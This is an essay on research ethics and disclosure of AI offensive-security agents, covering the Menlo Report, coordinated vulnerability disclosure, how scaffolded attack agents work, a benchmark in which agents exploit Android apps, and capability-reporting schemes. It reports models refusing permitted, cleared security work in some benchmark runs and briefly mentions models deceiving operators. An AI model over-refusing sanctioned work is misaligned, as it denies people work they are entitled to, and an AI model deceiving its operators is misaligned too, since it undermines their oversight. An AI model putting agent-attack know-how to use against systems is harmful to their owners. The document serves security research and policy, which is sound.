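# Disclosing dangerous AI capabilities and the principles of the Menlo Report

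## The Menlo Report, and what makes some AI research dangerous to publish

*The Menlo Report* (2012), by Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, is a set of ethical guidelines for research on computers and networks. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded it, and a working group of mostly computer scientists and lawyers wrote it. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), justice, and respect for law and public interest. Security researchers, who study how attackers break into computers and how to stop them, still use it when deciding what to study, whom to warn and what to publish. The guidelines are older than the AI systems that can now carry out a break-in on their own. The working group only partly foresaw the problem facing people who build such systems for research, which is that what they publish can attack people who had no connection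 with the research.

### From Belmont to Menlo

Three of the Menlo Report's four principles come from medicine. In 1972 the American public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which doctors had for decades observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men, and had withheld penicillin long after they knew that it worked. In 1974 Congress responded by setting up a national commission, which produced the Belmont Report in 1979. That report named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for research on human beings. Federal regulations gave them legal force in 1981, and fifteen more departments and agencies adopted the core of those regulations in 1991 as the Common Rule. As a result, an ethics board, called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States, must review federally funded research on human subjects. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication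 Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) tells this history at more length.

Computing research grew up mostly outside this system. By 2009 that had become awkward, in large part because of botnets, which are networks of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Researchers who want to understand a botnet may have to infiltrate it. In *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) describe how they took control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and credit-card details, for ten days. In that time they saw more than 180,000 infections and recorded almost 70 gigabytes of data.

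In *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research*, Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009) asked whether a researcher who can seize a botnet may also clean up the infected machines, which means altering and perhaps rebooting thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge. They found little help in the existing codes of conduct. A reader could approve a study by starting from one clause of the code of the ACM, a professional society for computing, or condemn the same study by starting from two others. Ethics boards were experienced in medicine and psychology and mostly lacked the technical knowledge to judge computer security research.

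Dittrich and colleagues also saw that publishing research could do damage. Patients in a medical study, or people like them, usually stand to gain from its results, whereas the subjects of botnet research are often criminals. A paper may help them more than it helps everyone else by showing them how to strengthen an attack or hide it better. If it describes a new and more potent type of malicious software, they could use the paper to build it.

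The workshops that led to the Menlo Report began the same year. Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, interviewed eleven of the fifteen participants named in the report and found that no single scandal had prompted the effort. One participant said, "We are not infecting people with syphilis." The group met ten to twelve times between 2009 and 2011, usually the day before or after meetings of PREDICT, a DHS programme for sharing records of network traffic with researchers. This schedule was convenient and largely determined who came. One participant remembered about fifty people at the first workshops, forty of them computer scientists. The organisers approached ethics scholars, but none volunteered. Social scientists and members of the public took no part in writing the report.

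In a notice dated 28 December 2011, DHS invited public comment on a draft of the report until 27 February 2012. The final version is dated 3 August 2012. A longer Companion followed in October 2013, with more detailed advice and real cases.

### Four principles and a wider test

Each principle comes with an application, meaning the thing that researchers actually have to do.

| Principle | Application | What researchers should do |
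|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Identifying stakeholders; informed consent | Let people choose freely whether to take part; consider people whom the research affects without targeting them; protect those who cannot decide for themselves |
| Beneficence | Balancing risks and benefits | Do no harm; make probable benefits as large and probable harms as small as possible; assess both systematically |
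| Justice | Fairness and equity | Give each person equal consideration; select subjects fairly; share out burdens and benefits fairly |
| Respect for law and public interest | Compliance; transparency and accountability | Find out which laws apply; be open about methods and results; answer for one's actions |

The working group added the fourth principle itself. Its members thought that Belmont's beneficence already implied it, but they listed it separately because many laws apply to computing research, those laws conflict from country to country, and what the law requires can differ from what serves the public interest.

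In a less visible change that matters more for AI, the working group wanted researchers to ask whether an activity has "human-harming potential", whoever the formal subjects may be. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who studies malicious software on a server can read that definition, decide that the study has no human subjects, and never speak to an ethics board. *The Menlo Report* gives examples of systems where research could hurt people who never enrolled in an experiment: malicious software in control of a hijacked machine, a medical device inside a patient, and the controllers that run critical infrastructure.

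The argument for the wider test is mostly about scale and speed. Bailey and colleagues compare a drug trial with an experiment on networked computers. In the trial, a person has to turn up, read and sign a form, and give blood, which is slow enough for a doctor to notice trouble and stop. A network experiment can affect millions of devices in seconds, and the researcher usually cannot tell who is using them.

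Asking only whether a study involves human subjects can leave possible harm to people undiscussed, as a later case shows. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that tested whether an outsider could slip flawed code into open-source software. The researchers tried it on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking its developers. When peer reviewers told them to consult their ethics board, the board ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. The researchers later withdrew the paper amid wide criticism.

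Nearly all security research could harm someone, however, so the wider test decides little on its own, and specific harms still have to be weighed against specific benefits. The working group accepted this, and warned that refusing to take any risk would prevent useful research. It made the first step a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone a study or its publication could affect, with the benefits and harms to each. The list includes malicious actors, because they can also read published research.

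### Guidance without force

The Menlo Report is not binding and recommends no particular means of enforcement. It also "deliberately does not explore alternate ethical paradigms", so it contains no argument for preferring Belmont's principles to, say, a theory that puts duties before consequences. Nor does it rank its own four principles. Relying on Belmont was partly practical, because American ethics boards already worked from it. Finn and Shilton suspect that the choice also had to do with who was not involved in writing the report.

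The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objected to the draft in February 2012. EPIC argued that federal privacy law already sets standards for handling personal data, and that DHS should follow that law instead of adopting non-binding principles, "which are not enforceable and provide few rights for individuals". Nextgov's *Watchdog group says DHS privacy guidance allows researchers to break the law* (2012) reported that EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, read the draft as permitting research decisions "contrary to law" so long as the researchers accepted responsibility for them.

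DHS answered the sixteen comments, including EPIC's, that December in its *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012). Officials wrote that the guidelines were not department policy and were mainly for academic and private researchers. They also wrote that DHS had neither the intention nor the authority to license any practice in the name of ethical research. The report would take no side where a law directly conflicted with a researcher's ethics.

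This only partly answers Rotenberg's complaint. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, the final text still advises researchers to have an "ethically defensible justification" and be ready to accept the consequences, which is hard to read as neutral. DHS conceded the point about enforcement, saying that the purpose was to advocate principles and that enforcement was up to others. EPIC was therefore right that the guidelines give an injured person no new legal claim.

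Finn and Shilton report that publishing the Menlo guidelines in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, could have started a formal rulemaking, but that DHS never completed the process. Whatever force the guidelines have comes instead through academic conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work and where a committee can reject a paper. It is unclear how much credit Menlo deserves for the conferences' interest in ethics. The Internet Measurement Conference began asking authors about ethical standards in 2009, three years before the final Menlo text, though two of the future Menlo authors sat on its committee.

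According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, DHS has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it, but they still call it the de facto reference for the field. Security conferences seem to agree. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of them and found that four refer authors to Menlo, directly or through another conference's rules. The report therefore still shapes what researchers in the field have to write about their work.

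### How an attack agent works

Companies have long hired people to break into their systems and find the weak points before a criminal does, a practice called penetration testing. The testers use software, but traditionally they decide what to do with it. One program scans for known weaknesses, and another delivers an attack that the tester has picked. In the last few years, researchers have let language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make these decisions instead.

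A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is the code and prompts (written instructions to the model) that connect it to tools and a task. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as gaining administrator rights on a certain machine, and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the machine's output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the attack succeeds or the scaffold stops it.

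This kind of software is an offensive agent when the model chooses and carries out the attack steps. Happe and Cito list the typical steps as scouting the target, exploiting a weakness, raising access rights, moving to neighbouring machines and copying data out. They still count an agent as offensive if a human approves each command, since the model proposes the attack. That approval gives little protection against misuse because, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, a criminal can approve everything.

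Two facts about these parts matter for publication. First, the model is exchangeable. Anyone who has the scaffold can often replace its model with another, years after the scaffold's makers released it and without their consent. Happe and colleagues cite an existing agent, cochise, whose reported success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the generation of models released around November 2025.

The second is that some models are open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. The provider of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests over a network, so the provider can keep records, refuse requests or cut users off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it privately if they have good enough hardware. These models often come with safeguards against malicious use, but Happe and colleagues note that users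 can bypass or remove them. Until recently, a capable attack agent needed one of the strongest closed models, which gave providers some control. That control is weakening because recent research has got competitive results from small models that people can run themselves.

Criminals have begun using language models in attacks. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation (an attack that locks up data for payment) carried out entirely by a language model. They also mention an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in which the intruders used an open-source scaffold that anybody could have downloaded.

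### Re-pointable capabilities

Happe and Cito call the offensive agent a "re-pointable capability", their term for any research artefact whose holder can aim it at targets its makers never chose.

A dataset of network traffic can expose the people whose traffic it contains, and perhaps their contacts. The Menlo group knew this danger best because it grew out of a data-sharing programme. The danger can be serious. In a 2007 paper that worried several members of the group, researchers showed how to de-anonymise a dataset that others had shared in good faith. But the records concern particular people, so a thief cannot use them against a stranger who does not appear in them. The owners can also remove names, restrict access or destroy the data when the study ends.

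An exploit is code that takes advantage of one particular flaw. Its holder can use it against strangers, but only on machines that have the flaw, and there are fewer of those as owners install the repair. An agent is not tied to one flaw. If one way in is closed, it can try another, so repairing any single product leaves it nearly as useful as before.

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring method, for measuring how well a model attacks or defends. Someone who steals it still needs an agent that can do the tasks. But if the researchers publish the benchmark together with the agent that scored best on it, they have supplied that agent too.

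Happe and colleagues address the objection that attack tools anyone can aim anywhere, such as Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits, are decades old. They accept that Metasploit put attacks into many more hands, but reply that it offered a curated set of attacks and left the choice of target to a human operator. With an agent, they argue, the tool's behaviour, the extent of its effects and the range of people able to use it all become hard to predict at once, so a limit on one can no longer make up for the lack of limits on the others. This is convincing as a point about degree but weaker as a claim to a clean break with the past, because the agent mainly removes the need for skill, and a skilled attacker with Metasploit could already do much of what an agent does.

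### A team with a decision to make

A hypothetical case can help test the principles. A university team builds an offensive agent and runs it against 100 test machines in its own laboratory. The agent breaks into 3 of them, each time through a flaw the software's makers already know about, and finds no new flaws. The agent's scaffold works with any model, open or closed. The team has written up the results and must now decide whether to publish the paper, the prompts and the code.

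The team has no human subjects under the Common Rule's definition, so an ethics board could approve the project with little scrutiny. Under Menlo's test, however, the team must consider people outside the laboratory who own or use machines that someone else might target with the agent.

The team can also decide separately whether to release the paper, the code and the prompts. The paper shows readers that the method works and roughly how, while the code lets them run it the same day. The prompts fall somewhere in between. They are easy to underrate because they look like ordinary prose in an appendix, but they contain much of the method in a form that a model can follow directly, and a competent programmer could write a new scaffold around them. Happe and Cito therefore count a paper that prints its attack prompts as having released something attackers can use, even without the code.

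## How vulnerability disclosure works, and why it does not fit a general attack capability

The university team would probably first try coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom security researchers already have for handling dangerous findings. Under this custom, often called responsible disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. This suits an attack agent much less well than a flaw in a particular program, mainly because it is unclear what the team would be waiting for.

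### From discovery to publication

Vulnerability disclosure starts when someone finds a flaw and works out who can fix it, usually the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. If several vendors share the flaw, or the finder needs help reaching them, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

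The finder then sends a private report. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, ranks it against other reports, and develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch (an update that removes the flaw). The parties then publish an advisory. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the last step is deployment, when the people who run the software install the patch. Until they do, they remain vulnerable to a flaw that attackers can now read about.

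The finder normally sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, because a vendor that faces no publicity can put off the repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days for the repair, plus 30 days for users to install it if the vendor finishes in time. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial in which the team also publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline date within about a week of each report.

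Deadlines are a compromise in an older dispute between supporters of full disclosure, who wanted to publish flaws and tools openly from the start, and vendors and coordinators, who preferred to settle things privately first. As Happe and colleagues recount, supporters of full disclosure thought that defenders had to know about a flaw in order to act, and that publicity would force them to. Which approach is better depends largely on whether attackers already know about the flaw, and the finder often cannot tell. If attackers are using it, secrecy mostly keeps the victims ignorant, while publication at least lets them switch off the affected feature. If attackers have not found it, publication reveals it to them.

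### A race between attackers and repairs

*The Menlo Report* warns that publishing the details of a vulnerability can give malicious actors "a blueprint for widespread and wide-ranging harm", and asks researchers to assess whether that harm might outweigh the intended benefits. Under the principle of justice, the report adds that developers may bear the burden of a public disclosure while attackers gain more from it in the short term than developers or users do. The benefit "is actually a function of time", because attackers may exploit the information faster than anyone can repair the flaw.

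An invented example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose 10,000 systems share a flaw. Once the details are public, each vulnerable system has a 0.1% chance of being compromised per day, so the expected number of compromises is initially 10 a day. The vendor has a patch ready on day 60, and every 30 days after that, half of the remaining unpatched systems install it.

If the finder publishes on day 0, attackers have 60 days before there is a patch, and the expected loss in that time is 60 × 10 = 600 compromises. After that, the daily loss shrinks along with the number of unpatched systems. The losses over all later days add up to 10 × 30/ln 2, or about 433 (ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69), which brings the total to about 1,030. If the finder waits until day 90, half of the systems have already updated, so the total is half of 433, or about 216, which is roughly four-fifths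 less than if the finder publishes on day 0.

This is a linear approximation, since it does not remove compromised systems from the pool. It also assumes that attackers learn nothing before publication. The 30-day halving is realistic. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which half had the patch after 27 days where updates installed silently, and after 41 days where users had to install them. With those figures, the example gives 180 and 356 compromises instead of 216, so the case for waiting still holds.

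The assumption about attackers is less certain. One older estimate, which Lbath and colleagues also cite, is that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, or about 1.4% in 90 days. Even if every rediscovery happened on the first day and led to attacks at the full rate, this would add only about 11 expected compromises. But if others rediscovered half of all flaws that quickly, waiting would lose half its value. AI makes rediscovery more likely, because people who run similar models on the same code may well find the same flaws.

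A patch can also reveal the flaw, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted-access model, wrote working exploits for browser engines within hours of seeing public patches. If attackers did this routinely, they would learn of the flaw on day 60 in the example, and the expected loss would be 433 even if the finder stayed silent until day 90. So far, public records do not show such a change. Among flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication, the median time from the public record to official confirmation of an attack has stayed between 2 and 5 days each year since 2022.

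Some finders are shortening their deadlines. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the company's 90-day limit with 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It allows a 14-day extension for vendors who are making progress. Once a patch exists, the company will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. In the invented example, publishing on day 30 with the patch still due on day 60 would raise the expected loss to about 730. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it gets the patch released sooner, or if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway.

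### When closing one flaw does not help

Now suppose the team publishes an agent instead of a flaw, with the other invented numbers unchanged. Owners patch as quickly as before, but the agent finds a new way in whenever they close an old one, so the number of vulnerable systems stays at 10,000. The expected loss is 10 compromises a day, continuing indefinitely after publication. A 90-day delay prevents 900 expected compromises, but does not reduce the daily loss that follows.

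| What becomes public | Period counted | Published on day 0 | Published on day 90 | Share avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw | 1 year | 1,030 | 216 | 79% |
| One flaw | 5 years | 1,030 | 216 | 79% |
| An agent that finds new flaws | 1 year | 3,650 | 2,750 | 25% |
| An agent that finds new flaws | 5 years | 18,250 | 17,350 | 5% |

(The five-year totals exceed 10,000 because attackers can compromise a system again after its owner has cleaned it up.)

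In absolute terms, the delay prevents slightly more compromises for the agent than for the single flaw. Preventing 900 compromises has some value, but that number grows only if defenders use the time to shrink the pool. If they cut it to 8,000 during the 90 days and kept it there, daily compromises would fall from 10 to 8. After 450 days, that reduction would have prevented as many compromises as the delay, and it would continue to prevent more. A team that delays its paper for three months without telling any defender why prevents only the 900.

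Assuming that the pool of flaws never shrinks is deliberately pessimistic, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic says that by the time its researchers had checked and reported one flaw that its model Claude had found in the Firefox browser, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program, though not every crash is a security flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, and another that found a decline in flaws in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. They also count 89,749 newly published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and the monthly number was still rising in October.

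Those records could mean that the supply of flaws is enormous or that defenders are finally working through it. Firefox gives some reason to hope for the second. Happe and colleagues report that it received 423 security fixes in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. A browser with a professional security team may run short of easy flaws, but this is much less likely for old software that nobody maintains or for machines whose owners never install available patches.

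### What the custom takes for granted

Coordinated disclosure requires a bounded flaw, an owner who can fix it, and a waiting period that ends. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, so researchers rarely have to think about them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users easily. Attackers could also often have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less than it seems to.

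Other kinds of security research have long lacked such a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The weakness was bounded and easy to describe, but there was no simple, completely effective countermeasure short of giving up the master-key system. Vendors could not fix the locks remotely, so a 90-day wait before publication would have changed little.

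AI researchers nevertheless borrowed the custom early. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called the staged release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics also based arguments on software security practice. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile, and one of them objected to a delay of several months, arguing that software flaws are often disclosed after only about one. Shevlane and Dafoe's reply, which applies to both sides, is that a delay that makes sense while a vendor writes a patch may make no sense for a model that has no patch.

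An offensive agent fits the custom of vulnerability disclosure about as badly as GPT-2 did. There is no particular defect to report, and it is not obvious who should receive a report. *The Menlo Report* says that researchers who cannot notify everyone affected should notify service providers, or others with the authority and capability to reduce the harm. For a flaw in a web server, that is the server's maker, but for an agent it might be every software maker whose products the agent could attack, and none of them could disable it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even when a flaw is in an AI system itself, the people who find it often do not know where to report it.

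The company behind the agent's model seems better placed to act on a disclosure, because it can train or configure the model to refuse. But an attacker whose model refuses can switch to another, since the team's scaffold works with any model and some models refuse less than others. *MobileCybench*, a benchmark from September 2026, ran five coding agents on attack tasks. The two agents built on Anthropic's models refused in 25% and 42% of their runs, although Anthropic had cleared the account for security work. The available records of the other three agents contained no refusals, and one of them scored highest.

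Without a defect to repair or an owner to repair it, the waiting period has no natural end. The team could choose 90 days, but nothing in particular would have happened by then to make publication safer. It could instead wait for some improvement in defence, such as a fall in the number of exposed machines. That would give the wait a purpose, but the team would have to choose the threshold itself, and the threshold might never be met.

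### Reporting what the agent finds

Happe and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose nature of agents makes responsible disclosure "practically infeasible". Someone who writes an exploit for one product can contact its maker and withhold the code until a patch is out, or even until users have installed it. An agent's builder has no particular product in mind. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to break into systems, because the builder supplies methods and tools without specifying the attack. A university cannot sensibly notify every company that its graduates might attack.

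Each flaw an agent finds can still go through the ordinary disclosure process. Happe and colleagues recommend that researchers report such flaws in the standard way, because a vendor is owed the same notice whether a person or a language model found the flaw. Their claim that disclosure is infeasible therefore holds only for the agent itself.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents attack private copies of 13 open-source Android apps. A test harness replays each attack and runs automatic checks, 495 in all, to see whether it broke a rule such as "no other app may change the phone's recorded location". The researchers found 23 previously unreported flaws while building and running the benchmark, and they reported all of them. Maintainers have confirmed 12, of which they have patched 7 and acknowledged 5. Six flaws now have entries in the public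 CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

One of these flaws was in the app for Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. The app accepted location messages from any other app on the phone. An agent running GPT-5.5 wrote a malicious app that forged such a message, which could have unlocked the door for a burglar. After the maintainers released a fix in version 2026.5.3, Zhang and colleagues could describe the attack in detail. Coordinated disclosure worked just as it would have if a person had found the flaw.

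The researchers divided their other material the same way. They released the harness, the 13 test environments, the checks and, for five flaws that were already public, matched vulnerable and patched versions of the apps. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, and promised to add the remaining matched versions as fixes ship. This is more careful than publishing everything at once, and other researchers can still use the benchmark.

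Withholding the exploits may protect the unpatched flaws less than it appears to. The five agents reproduced 19 flaws between them, but all five found the same 4, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Somebody who downloads the harness and points a similar agent at the same apps may well recreate some of the withheld exploits. The release was still easier to defend than the university team's would be, because Zhang and colleagues used coding agents that were already available and did not have to decide whether to publish a new one. If the university team publishes its agent but withholds the exploits, other people can use the agent to write more.

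Reporting findings one at a time is also limited by how many reports the recipients can handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so that share should rise. But Claude models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws over the preceding year, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits the rate of disclosure. It also has human-confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported, for lack of capacity.

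Maintainers can fix a far larger share of flaws when the reports are few and well chosen. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported through curated programmes, compared with 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. They caution that the programmes differ in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap. A finder who wants flaws fixed should still probably send fewer and better reports. Anthropic proposes this in its policy, where it promises to match its pace to what maintainers can absorb, but an attacker with the same agent needs only one unfixed flaw.

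The university team could follow all of this advice and have nothing to report, because its agent exploited only flaws that the software's makers already knew about. The team would still have an agent that could break into other people's unpatched machines.

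## Ways to disclose a capability that cannot be patched

Nobody can patch the university team's agent, but the team can still warn people about it. Capability disclosure means telling developers, defenders, governments or the public that an AI system can do something dangerous. The warning gives them time to prepare, for example by tightening a model's safeguards or fixing the systems attackers would probably try first.

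That time is useful only while attackers cannot use the capability themselves. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, say that malicious actors must be unaware that the capability exists or unable to access a system that has it. The team can no longer keep the general idea secret, because criminals already use language models in attacks. Limiting access is more promising because, although anyone can get a model, for now only the team has the prompts and code.

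### Telling the company behind the model

The simplest option is to write privately to the company whose model the agent uses. The public learns nothing at first, and the company can restrict its own service. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, or withdraw the model.

Several companies have channels for such reports, but they are hard to find and use. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, four of which belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Someone who finds the right form still has to work out whether their discovery is in scope. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports of only three. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

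A private report works best for a safeguard bypass, a way to get a model to do what its provider trained or configured it to refuse. The provider can reproduce the bypass and then retrain the model or add a filter, which is something like a patch. If the same bypass works on several companies' models, the finder has to tell each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The provider of an open-weight model can improve the next version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

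An offensive agent may work without bypassing the model's safeguards. If the model never refused, the company could reasonably respond to a report by saying that the model is working as intended. The report might still help the company recognise the agent's requests and close accounts that send them, at least until the attacker moved to another model.

### A government clearinghouse

A company can restrict only its own models. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed a central office, preferably inside the US government, that would receive reports about any advanced model and pass them to whoever could respond. They interviewed 66 experts and based the design loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

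The process starts with a finder, who might be the model's developer, an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports the evidence to the developer and to the central office, called the coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the government agency responsible for that kind of danger. For a serious capability, it also convenes a working group of defenders, who can include AI companies and the operators of threatened systems, to check the evidence and respond. The capability becomes public only later.

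In their worked example, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS. CISA verifies the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the same model to find flaws in power grids and similar systems, and work together to patch them. A year later, a hostile state with a comparable model attacks but achieves very little.

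O'Brien and colleagues thought the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one report prevents an attack on a power grid. They expected most reports to come from the 5 to 10 companies that build the most advanced models.

The example works out well because the company notices the danger before anyone else can use the model, so defenders get a year in which attackers have no access. A university team that builds a scaffold around models already on sale cannot give defenders that year. The office might not even want the team's report, because the proposal starts with tests of models and mentions scaffolds only as a possible later extension.

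Finders may also have reasons to keep quiet. Companies worry that an agency will leak their trade secrets. Someone who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could commit a crime just by receiving the answer. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its operators, had no obvious agency to deal with them when O'Brien and colleagues wrote. Their aim of giving defenders "maximal time" also leaves unclear when an independent researcher may publish.

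The American reporting system they hoped to strengthen no longer exists. It rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026 parts of the process exist, mostly as arrangements between particular companies and governments. For example, Anthropic has discussed its strongest models' attack abilities with US officials, and a British government institute has tested one of those models.

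An outsider has no equally clear route. CERT/CC accepts only vulnerability reports, but for any AI system, and CISA's form is for security incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of incidents, meaning harm that has already happened. None of these routes fits well when an agent works as designed and has not yet hurt anyone.

### One form, many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system, to address the problem of where to send a report. The finder fills in one form and can send the result to many organisations at once. The design drew on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

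The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the software directs the finder to the proper authorities and the ordinary process stops, because merely possessing the material can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. There are up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The finder can then download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. The software writes the report in a standard format that the recipients' systems can read.

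The finder decides who sees what, and FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy. This is sensible because a single store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

FLARE-AI suits capability disclosure mainly because it accepts hazards as well as flaws and incidents. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which clearly covers an offensive agent. The automatic routing suits agents less well, because it relies on the finder naming the affected system. The university team could name only the model it tested, leaving other developers uninformed, or name every model that might work, alerting dozens of companies that can do little about the capability and might leak the report.

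Delivering a report also does not oblige anyone to act on it. Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more flaws being reported or to faster fixes.

### Publishing results in tiers

Private warnings do not help the public judge whether a company's model is safe. To help the public do that, the company has to publish some of its test results without giving instructions to people who would misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, offers a scheme for reporting such results in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The scheme covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

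| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, ways of making the model perform better |
| Private | The model's developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific exploitable weaknesses, training data, private test questions |

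Information can change tier depending on the results. A report would normally name the models tested, but not if that would direct people to one that is unusually easy to misuse. If the model is already public, the Forum leans towards naming it, so that outside experts can help. A weakness that was kept private can be disclosed more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

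Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted developers to disclose more when they say that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because outsiders need to check a reassuring claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. But readers would then learn most about the models that are least dangerous. If developers did this consistently, a suddenly vague report would suggest that a model had become dangerous.

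The scheme is harder to apply to offensive agents. The Forum puts detailed descriptions of scaffolding in the middle tier, although it notes that many experts would make them public. The scaffold is only one detail of the method in a biology test, but it is the main thing the university team built, so moving it to the middle tier removes most of what another researcher would want. The team would also need a trusted network to share it with, which a company in the Forum has and a small research group may not.

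The STREAM reporting standard offers a way around part of this problem. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. It lists what a developer should report, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, how human experts scored, and what result would have shown the model to be dangerous. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer shows it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

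Readers then do not have to rely on the developer's word alone, but they still cannot repeat the experiment and have to trust the third party. STREAM measures how well a developer describes its tests, so a poor test can score highly if the description is complete. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend the standard to cybersecurity. For an offensive agent, the third party could run the code itself and confirm the success rate, which would be more convincing than if it only read a confidential appendix.

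### Releasing part of the work

Academic researchers more often have to decide how much of their own material to release. When they publish a paper, they can leave out the prompts, share the code only on request, or withhold both the prompts and the code. Everyone still learns that the method works, but an attacker has to redo some of the work.

The work needed to rebuild a withheld agent depends on what the paper contains. If it explains each step of the attack, a programmer can ask a language model to write new prompts that do the same thing. Withholding then delays attackers for as long as they need to rebuild the agent. The discussion of delays used an invented rate of 10 expected compromises for each day that attackers have the agent. At that rate, if an attacker needs 60 days to rebuild it from the paper alone but only 5 days with the prompts, withholding both the prompts and the code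 prevents 600 expected compromises, while withholding only the code prevents 50.

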